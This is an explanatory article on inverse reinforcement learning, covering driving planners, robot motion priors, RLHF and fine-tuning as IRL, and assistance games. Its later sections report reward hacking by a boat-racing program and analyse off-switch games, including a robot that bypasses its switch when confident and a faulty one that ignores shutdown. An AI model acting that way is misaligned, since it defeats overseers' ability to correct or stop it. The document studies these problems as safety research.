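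The estimate is rough because each planner had only about 15 takeovers. The takeovers also depended on the safety driver's judgement, and a substantial number did not end in a collision when the team replayed them in simulation. Tomov and colleagues argue that takeovers still measure how safe the car feels to a passenger. The two planners were much closer in simulation, with front collisions in 3% of test cases for TreeIRL and 4% for the search alone. The scorer reduced jerk but slightly increased the number of excessive accelerations.

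The search follows a hand-written reward that penalises collisions and small gaps with a weight of 10, speeds that differ from the limit with a weight of 0.1, and jerk with a weight of 0.05. When a car cuts in, this reward steers the search towards braking, and TreeIRL then uses the learned reward to pick a gradual way of braking. Neither reward handles steering or lane changes, because TreeIRL only controls speed along the middle of a lane. Even on this restricted task, a takeover every 18 miles is far too frequent for a car with no driver.

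The tests offer limited evidence on whether inferring a reward works better than imitation. In 7,051 simulated scenes, a planner that Motional trained by imitation alone had an at-fault collision rate of 5%, compared with 1% for both DriveIRL and TreeIRL. However, the imitation planner produced its own trajectory, while the other two chose from candidates that conventional software had constructed. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from the effect of the candidates.

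### Is a scorer of candidates really IRL?

Motional's scorers meet the narrow definition of IRL because they use demonstrations to infer a numerical score for how good each trajectory is. They also use the maximum entropy formula. The calculation is a choice model of the kind economists use, similar to the three-route example but with a hundred options. Because the features describe consequences, such as time to a collision, the scorers can rank a manoeuvre that no human performed in the data.

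But Tomov and colleagues also describe the training as a classification problem, which is in some ways a better description. The scorer learns which trajectory on a list is nearest to what a human did, according to a formula that engineers chose. TreeIRL's formula counts errors in speed five times as much and gives later parts of the trajectory less weight. The training never tests the score on trajectories that the generator would not propose, so a planner that searched freely for the highest score might find an absurd one.

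An experiment with DriveIRL supports the same conclusion. When Phan-Minh and colleagues used the human's exact path as the right answer instead of the generated path closest to it, the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55. A reward that captured good driving in general should not get worse when it learns from the path a human actually drove. The researchers explain that the human's path differs in kind from the generated ones and is not available when the car drives. The network may have learned to recognise recorded paths, which would help little in ranking generated ones.

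IRL would be used more fully if the search used the learned reward to determine which trajectories the car considers. Tomov and colleagues suggest this as future work. For now, their reward serves as the last stage of a planner that can already avoid crashes.

### Driverless commercial service

Aurora began commercial driverless operations in May 2025 (Jain and Rajput, 2026, *Aurora Innovation poised for sharp revenue takeoff through 2030*). At first, its trucks still carried an observer because the truck maker Paccar was concerned about prototype parts (Trucking Dive). By June 2026, Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles autonomously (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). In July, Aurora launched a second generation of trucks with nobody behind the wheel, and its network then had ten driverless routes (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless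 Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

Drew Bagnell, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on maximum entropy IRL, describes the company's planner in a company article, *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024). The planner proposes possible behaviours and ranks them many times a second, using a reward learned from expert human driving. Bagnell names maximum entropy IRL as one of the core techniques. Where human examples are missing or uninformative, people label the results of virtual tests, so the reward also draws on human judgements of a kind that only the wide sense of IRL includes.

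Written rules cover situations where learning is weakest, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Even expert drivers may never have encountered one, so their recorded behaviour offers little guidance. Aurora also writes rules for requirements it sees no point in learning, such as that the truck must not leave the road. Bagnell gives no figures for how much the learned reward improves driving beyond these rules.

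His article appeared ten months before the commercial launch, and Aurora may have changed the planner since. An undated Aurora job advertisement describes planning models on the truck trained with imitation learning and reinforcement learning. It does not mention IRL, although some engineers count IRL as a type of imitation learning. Based on the public evidence, IRL probably helps to drive trucks that carry commercial freight with no human at the wheel.

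The published material on other companies is mostly about research. Drago Anguelov, who leads research at the robotaxi company Waymo, has described in a talk a trajectory-planning agent that uses IRL, but this doesn't establish what controls the company's taxis. Baidu USA's patent document *Auto-tuning motion planning system for autonomous vehicles* covers the ranking method from Apollo but doesn't show that a commercial service uses it.

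### Robots that learn from a classifier

Candidate motions are harder to generate for legged robots than for cars, because a walking robot has to coordinate dozens of joints and the forces on its feet. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced the influential approach here. It showed mathematically that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to matching how often the expert visits each combination of state and action. A program that only needs to match the expert can therefore aim for this directly, without inferring a reward first.

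The method alternates between training a classifier and training the learner's policy. The learner acts in a simulator, and the classifier learns to distinguish its states and actions from the expert's. The learner then improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for states and actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. As the learner improves, the classifier has to detect subtler differences.

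If D is the probability that the classifier assigns to "expert", the reward is −log(1 − D). A perfect classifier would set D to the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the expert's and the learner's. So if the expert does something three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the reverse is true, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The learner therefore shifts towards what it does less often than the expert.

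Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks, including making a humanoid figure run. From a small number of demonstrations, the learner nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and on most tasks it needed fewer demonstrations than behaviour cloning. But it needed a great deal of practice in the simulator.

Training produces a policy but no usable reward. Once the learner matches the expert, even a perfect classifier cannot distinguish them, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for everything that either of them does. A second robot trained on this final reward would earn as much for falling over as for running, as long as both occurred in the data. Adversarial IRL, the method from the Shanghai taxi study, changes the classifier's structure to try to recover a reward that transfers.

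### Motion priors and the robots that use them

Robot builders have used the classifier to reward a style of movement while specifying the goal themselves. *AMP: Adversarial Motion Priors for Stylized Physics-Based Character Control* (2021), by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues, adds two rewards together. Engineers write the task reward, for example for moving at a requested speed. A classifier provides the style reward, which is higher when the movement resembles recordings of a person or an animal. The recordings show poses but not the forces that produced them, so the classifier takes pairs of successive poses as input instead of states and actions.

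The classifier is trained to output 1 for recorded movement and −1 for the learner's. The style reward is 1 − 0.25(D − 1)², where D is the classifier's output, with a minimum of zero. An output of 1 gives the full reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives nothing. The learner can combine recorded movements in whatever order the task requires, because the classifier only scores how natural each short transition looks.

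Peng's team worked with simulated characters. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Alejandro Escontrela and colleagues applied the method to a real four-legged robot, using a few seconds of motion data from a German shepherd. Without such data, engineers typically write a long list of penalties to stop a robot from stamping, shaking or wasting energy. The style reward replaced that list, and the robot used less energy than one trained with the penalties.

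In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Yushi Wang and colleagues (2025) later extended motion priors to humanoid robots that find the ball with their own cameras, and used the resulting controller in real RoboCup matches. This is a harder test than walking across a laboratory because the ball and the other players move unpredictably. However, RoboCup is still a research competition, and the soccer skills depend on a task reward that people designed.

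Motion priors recover a style of movement but not a goal. The recordings don't show why the dog was running, and the task reward alone determines where the robot goes. Even the style reward depends on the learner it was trained against, so engineers usually train a new classifier for each task. Motional's planner divides the work in a similar way: people specify where the car should go and what it must not hit, and the data determine how smoothly it brakes. Other robot builders have dropped the inferred reward and train large models to imitate recorded actions.

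## The view that language model training already relies on it

Language models also start by imitating recorded behaviour, in the form of a huge amount of text. Developers then usually train them further on a reward inferred from human judgements, so IRL in the broad sense is already one of the most widely used ideas in AI.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that language model training already relies on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They describe writing text as a Markov decision process without a reward function. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the end. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers have to learn the reward from people. Other researchers go further and argue that supervised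 fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, is itself a form of IRL.

### How RLHF works

An early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which describes training models to summarise Reddit posts. The method has four steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers. In this case, the examples were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts.

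2. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for this, and the accompanying paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reports more than 64,000 comparisons.

3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. It uses this formula:

   P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

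4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a reward of 0.5 and summary B a reward of 1.0. The formula predicts a 38% chance that a contractor will prefer A. If the contractor does pick A, training raises A's reward and lowers B's, each in proportion to the remaining 62%. With a step size of 1, A's reward rises to 1.12 and B's falls to 0.38, and the predicted chance for A becomes 68%. In practice, training adjusts the network's parameters, so the rewards of similar summaries change too.

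The penalty in step 4 has a strength, β. In the ideal solution, each summary's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose A and B are the only possible summaries, the language model initially writes A 20% of the time, and A's reward is higher by 1. After training with β at 0.5, the model would write A 65% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would write A almost every time. A weak penalty is risky because the reward model has learned from a limited range of summaries, and OpenAI found that optimizing too strongly for its scores eventually made the summaries worse.

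With a suitable penalty, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also preferred its summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. Length explains part of the improvement, because the contractors tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. Correcting for length reduced the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 70% to 65%. The models also summarized news articles well, even though all the human comparisons concerned Reddit posts.

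### What RLHF shares with IRL

The formula in step 3 is Boltzmann rationality with two options instead of the three routes in the earlier example. Both methods assume that people choose according to a hidden reward, with some randomness, and look for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely.

The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows precisely how IRL and RLHF are connected. IRL models the choice of one answer from all the answers someone could have given. If only two answers are possible, and the starting model favours neither, the IRL formula becomes the RLHF formula.

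However, language model training uses a different kind of evidence. Contractors state which summary is better and give up nothing by picking one over another, whereas taxi drivers reveal their preferences by driving and have to pay the toll if they take a toll road.

The computation in RLHF is also much simpler. An RLHF reward model usually scores a complete answer, so fitting it is like fitting a model of one-off choices and avoids the planning step that makes maximum entropy IRL so slow. Zeng and colleagues add that RLHF normally fits the reward once and then trains the language model on it, while IRL keeps updating the two in turn.

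Even researchers who use IRL in the broad sense sometimes distinguish it from RLHF. A table in Sun and van der Schaar's survey lists RLHF under preference-based reinforcement learning, in a separate row from IRL.

### Supervised fine-tuning as IRL

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example answer, given the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning for text. Researchers normally contrast behaviour cloning with IRL, but *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as one IRL method, inverse soft-Q learning.

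Inverse soft-Q learning is a version of maximum entropy IRL that searches for Q, the value of each action, instead of the reward. With no discounting, the reward is Q minus the value of the next state: r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′).

A language model already computes numbers that can serve as Q. Before it produces a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula that maximum entropy IRL uses, π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

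For each example answer, inverse soft-Q learning adds up Q(s,a) − V(s′) over the tokens and subtracts the value of the starting state. It looks for the Q that makes this total as large as possible. For an answer with three tokens, and a value of zero once the answer is complete, the total is:

(Q₁ − V₂) + (Q₂ − V₃) + Q₃ − V₁ = (Q₁ − V₁) + (Q₂ − V₂) + (Q₃ − V₃)

The two sides contain the same terms in a different order. Each bracket on the right is the log-probability of one token, so the brackets add up to the log-probability of the whole answer, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

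The proof requires that there is no discounting, that each action has only one possible result, and that large rewards are not penalized. Text generation always meets the second condition, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. The other two are choices about how to set up the problem.

The result is less powerful than it may sound, because the same algebra assigns a reward to any language model, however bad. The implied reward for a token differs from the token's log-probability only by V terms, which cancel over a whole answer except for a constant set by the prompt. The model's reward is therefore, in effect, its own log-probability, and maximum entropy training on that reward would leave the model unchanged rather than improve it.

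### Extracting a reward for each token

Li and colleagues saved a copy of the model halfway through fine-tuning. Their reward for a token is its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under that copy. A token whose probability rose from 20% to 40% gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, while a token whose probability fell gets a negative reward. Reinforcement learning on this reward pushes the model further in the direction the second half of fine-tuning took it.

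In one example, the researchers took a correct calculation of overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate and changed the multiplier to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed.

They then tried the method on four models, using 100,000 example answers for fine-tuning and the same prompts for reinforcement learning. The percentages in this table show how often another language model, GPT-4o, preferred the new model's answers to the fine-tuned model's on three sets of instructions. A score of 50% would mean no improvement. MT-Bench scores answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10.

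| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32, 5.54 |

Giving each token its own reward usually worked better than giving the total once at the end of the answer. The difference was largest for Mistral, which got worse with a single reward at the end.

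The improvement depended on the half-trained baseline, which the proof does not supply. When the researchers used the final model's log-probabilities alone, the new model scored below 50% in 11 of 12 comparisons. They attribute this to answer length, because log-probabilities are never positive, so a shorter answer tends to have a higher total.

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier study from Google DeepMind (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024), also supports this view. It rewrites inverse soft-Q learning as supervised fine-tuning plus one extra term, the square of the implied reward. This term discourages large rewards and ties each token's probability to the value of what follows. When its weight is zero, the method reduces to supervised fine-tuning.

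The researchers tested this on summarisation, translation and school mathematics, using T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small version of PaLM 2. Performance was slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the answers were more varied. Each training update took 4% longer on the smallest T5 model they timed and 31% longer on the largest.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the implied rewards were higher for better answers. When they used a version of the method that trained partly on the model's own outputs, the correlation between reward and a standard measure of quality was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, all three correlations were close to zero. So supervised fine-tuning may be IRL in a mathematical sense, but the reward it implies is almost uncorrelated with quality unless researchers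 modify the method.

### Learning a reward from example answers

Other researchers learn the reward with a separate network, alternating between training it and training the language model, as in the adversarial methods for robots. The most striking results come from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Edison Scientific. Its separate network is a second language model, called the judge. The judge estimates the probability that an answer is one of the examples, and the model being trained receives that probability as its reward.

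The examples contain final answers but no reasoning, so the model has to discover useful reasoning by itself. The researchers compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples and with reinforcement learning from an automatic check of each answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Training method | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Arithmetic puzzles in code | Chemical formulas |
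|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Automatic check | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Learned judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

The judge had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. Smaller judges gave worse results, such as 71.8% on the code puzzles with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The judge's small leads over the automatic check in the first two columns are within the margin of error, and training ran longer with the judge than with the check. Still, matching an automatic check without access to one is a substantial result.

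Supervised fine-tuning failed at multiplication, where it trains a model to state the product without intermediate steps. It performed best by a wide margin on the chemistry task, in which the model reads a molecule's structure from a line of text and counts its atoms. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less for that task.

The same team used a 235-billion-parameter judge to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. Evaluators with a biomedical PhD, or studying for one, saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% before this training and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three commercial models. Five language models given the same task chose wrongly 35% of the time. The test measures how real an abstract looks,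 not how good the research is. Because the model had only a title, it invented the preliminary findings in its abstracts.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one model for both roles. The model writes an answer, then compares it with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's, or declares a tie. The paper reports gains over other methods that had no automatic check, including supervised fine-tuning with and without written reasoning. The gains were 13.7% in accuracy on number puzzles with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 8.2% in accuracy on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 19.1% in win rate against expert poems.

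### Learning from reasoning and from small sets of examples

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge on the reasoning that experts gave with their answers and used its scores as the reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% after this training and 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Across three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions, IRL did better in seven of nine cases. Using the same reward to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points.

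There are two reasons to be cautious about the seven wins. First, the researchers tried rewards at three levels of detail and counted the best one in each case. Giving a reward for every token instead of one at the end lowered the GSM8K score from 85.8% to 38.4%, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with their token rewards. Second, the judge learned to treat the model's reasoning as good if it reached the same final answer as the expert, which comes close to an automatic check when a problem has one right answer. *rePIRL* (2026) proposes another way to learn rewards for reasoning steps from expert examples alone.

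IRL can also produce a reward that people can read. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) built one from eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to adapt its answers to adults or children. This table shows how often a language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

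| Training method | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| IRL alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then IRL | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With plenty of examples, IRL worked better as an addition to supervised fine-tuning than as a replacement for it. When Wiliński and colleagues instead used the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward, the fine-tuned model's win rate fell to 73.8%. The examples therefore contained useful information about how to weigh the features. Despite the paper's title, the example answers came from GPT-5.1, not from humans.

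Zeng and colleagues also started from a fine-tuned model, Mistral-7B, and ran two rounds of IRL. Its MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.60. A related method that skips the separate reward model reached 6.16 after one round, then fell to 3.29 after the second.

### Does the connection matter in practice?

A sceptic can accept all of this mathematics and still deny that language models owe much to IRL. OpenAI's article on summaries says that its approach follows from the company's earlier work on human feedback and lists similar work on dialogue, translation and other tasks, but it does not mention IRL. The comparison formula also predates IRL, and Zeng and colleagues trace it to models of how people tell sensations apart and choose a means of transport. RLHF and IRL may resemble each other because both borrowed from the study of choice. If so, calling RLHF a kind of IRL credits IRL research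 with a success it did not produce.

One reply is that the shared theory suggests new methods. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the same equations can be used to infer a reward from demonstrations or from comparisons, and asked why developers use only comparisons. They describe a method that fits a single reward to both. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, this reward was right 72.6% of the time, a small gain over the 71.2% for a reward fitted to comparisons alone.

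The IRL practice of updating the reward as the model changes may be more valuable. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of biomedical papers without telling it the subject. With a fixed judge, 125 of 128 abstracts ended up about microplastics in Pacific oysters. The abstracts were biomedical and stayed varied when the judge was updated throughout training. The two judges were different language models, so the updating may not explain the whole difference.

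The shared theory also predicts shared failures. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer changes none of the probabilities in the RLHF formula, so comparisons cannot determine a reward completely. Combining different people's judgements causes another problem, which Zeng and colleagues illustrate with three people who rank three answers:

- one prefers answer 3 to 1, and 1 to 2;
- another prefers 2 to 3, and 3 to 1;
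- the last prefers 1 to 2, and 2 to 3.

People can each rank three answers consistently while two thirds of them prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No single reward can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting reward scores all three answers equally and predicts an even split for every pair. IRL can have the same problem when it fits one reward to the behaviour of many people. These predictions are useful, but the older theory of choice would have been enough to make them.

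The practical case would be much stronger if a leading company trained its released models on rewards inferred from demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues show that Google DeepMind has experimented with this, but they present it as research and do not say that Google used it for a released model. In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues, including Wulfmeier, were still asking why existing methods learn rewards only from comparisons. This suggests that IRL in the narrow sense was not yet a standard part of training language models.

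## The view that advanced AI will need to infer what people want

Stuart Russell, who posed the modern IRL problem with Andrew Ng, thinks that today's training methods are the wrong basis for much more capable AI. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that nobody can write down everything people care about, so machines should stay uncertain about their objective and learn it from human behaviour. He counts commands, requests and even social institutions as behaviour, so his argument is for IRL in the wide sense.

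### Why a written objective can fail

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that this works for games such as chess but fails in the real world, where people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that pursued an incomplete objective of this kind. The researchers trained it to play a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored 20% higher on average than human players.

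A less capable boat-racing program might never have found the lagoon where it could score points without finishing the race. Russell expects such problems to become more serious as machines improve, because a better planner finds more ways to raise its score by sacrificing things the objective leaves out. A very capable system would also have reason to gather resources and stop people from interfering, since it can't achieve its objective once someone has switched it off. OpenAI's researchers could stop the boat and change its reward, but people might not be able to correct a system that resists.

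Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. Its only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.

2. At first, it is uncertain what those preferences are.

3. Its information about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Uncertainty about what people want affects what a machine does only when the machine can learn more, for example by asking a question or waiting for someone's reaction. If an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −4, and the machine can never find out which, it should treat the action as worth 3, just as if it were certain of that value.

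Training a machine to imitate people also avoids the need to write an objective. OpenAI listed imitation as a possible remedy for the boat's behaviour, because most people would try to finish the race. The boat therefore shows that written objectives can fail, but it doesn't show that inferring a reward is the only alternative. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) objects that a machine trained to imitate people will probably acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade someone to marry it. His argument about how imitation works is plausible, but he gives no experimental evidence for it in the talk.

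Russell also rejects trying to learn people's preferences perfectly before releasing a system. He discussed this in an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI shelved a model that did poorly in alignment tests. According to a Ukrainian report on the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he called a machine that knows exactly what people want an unattainable goal. He thinks the machine has to keep learning while it works.

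### How an assistance game works

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these ideas into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a set of numbers θ. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only which values are possible and how likely each is. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. Both try to maximise the expected total of the shared reward.

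In ordinary IRL, a robot that watched someone make coffee and adopted that person's reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game would try to get it for the person. Unlike an assistance game, ordinary IRL also assumes that people act as though nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot about coffee, because it doesn't show where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

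To illustrate the value of teaching, the paper describes a person and a robot that make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The slightly inefficient demonstration loses 0.02 but adds 4.1 to the value of what the robot makes. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

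The robot has a similar reason to ask questions. If it knows nothing about θ, its best choice is 50 of each, which is always worth 50. If it could learn θ exactly by asking, it would get about 67.8 on average, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by less than 17.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The efficient demonstrator typically went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator also visited other valuable areas. A robot using maximum entropy IRL performed better after the teaching demonstrations than after the efficient ones. But both demonstrators were programs, and the researchers acknowledge that real people will not follow a strategy worked out for them in advance.

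### Would the machine let people switch it off?

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers asked whether a robot of this kind would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a person. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

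This table gives the average value of each choice in two invented cases. An action worth +10 or −20 could be a financial trade that the robot is unsure its owner would want.

| Possible values of the action | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60% likely) or −20 (40% likely) | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| +10 (90% likely) or −5 (10% likely) | 8.5 | 0 | 9 | 6.15 |

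In the first case, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A person who errs 30% of the time allows a good action 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. Deferring is still the best choice then, because it is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. The robot would stop deferring only if the person erred more than about 43% of the time.

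In the second case, the robot is more confident and has less to lose. Deferring to the same person is worth 6.15, so the robot does better by bypassing the switch, which is worth 8.5. It would defer only to someone who erred less than about 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if the action could be either good or bad. For people who make mistakes, they derived a formula that applies when the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

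Advantage of deferring = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

U is the action's true value, π(U) is the chance that the person allows it, and π′(U) is how fast that chance rises with U. A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes deferring more attractive, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad makes it less attractive. If people press the switch at random, π′ is zero and the robot gains nothing by deferring to them.

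When the researchers apply the formula to human error, they assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirmed that a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want.

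Sometimes a machine should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that wrongly thinks an adult is unreliable would ignore the adult for the same reason. The incentive to defer also weakens as the machine learns, because learning can move it from the first row of the table to the second. Designers can't solve this by making the machine permanently unsure, since it would then be of little use.

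### When the machine's model is wrong

A confident machine that bypasses the switch does no harm on average if its probabilities are right. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when a programming error makes them wrong. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, so the risky action appears to be worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and ignores an instruction to shut down. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't prevent this, because the error is in a part of the model that it treats as certain.

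The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 when θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the states where the command works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

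One reply is to make the robot uncertain about the form of the reward as well as θ. Carey accepts that the reassuring theorems hold if the designers get everything right, but argues that no machine could reason about every possible reward. Another reply, from Milli and colleagues, is to have the robot follow orders at first and check whether its model predicts those orders. This might reveal a sign error, because the human would keep recommending actions that the model rates as worse. Carey responds that any such check would miss the errors it wasn't designed to find.

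His objection refutes the claim that uncertainty guarantees obedience, but not the weaker claim that uncertainty helps. A machine with a fixed objective and the same sign error would also ignore the shutdown command. A shutdown mechanism should therefore work even if the machine's model of human preferences is wrong.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are difficult to solve because the machine has to plan for what it might learn as well as what it might do. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presented a much faster exact method that also allowed for human error. Experiments still had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised that number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

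They used a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person can see the plan of a house, while the assistant has to work out what the person is building. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold air or one of nine types of block. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each incorrect one.

Standard reinforcement learning barely worked. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it learned to place almost none, and even the best version built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do:

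1. A neural network uses the actions so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each position.

2. The same network predicts what the person will do next.

3. Monte Carlo tree search, the method Motional used in TreeIRL, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next action.

4. After each batch of practice, the network trains on the correct plans and the actions the person really took.

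The assistant practised with a simulated person. Simulated people who only tried to maximise reward built much faster than real ones, and the assistants trained with them were the least helpful. The team got better results from a model that combined planning with imitation of five real people recorded over 18 building sessions.

The next table shows how the assistants performed with this simulated person on houses not seen in training. The autocomplete assistant predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident, much as a coding assistant completes a line. The fine-tuned assistant also imitates a human expert helper.

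| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

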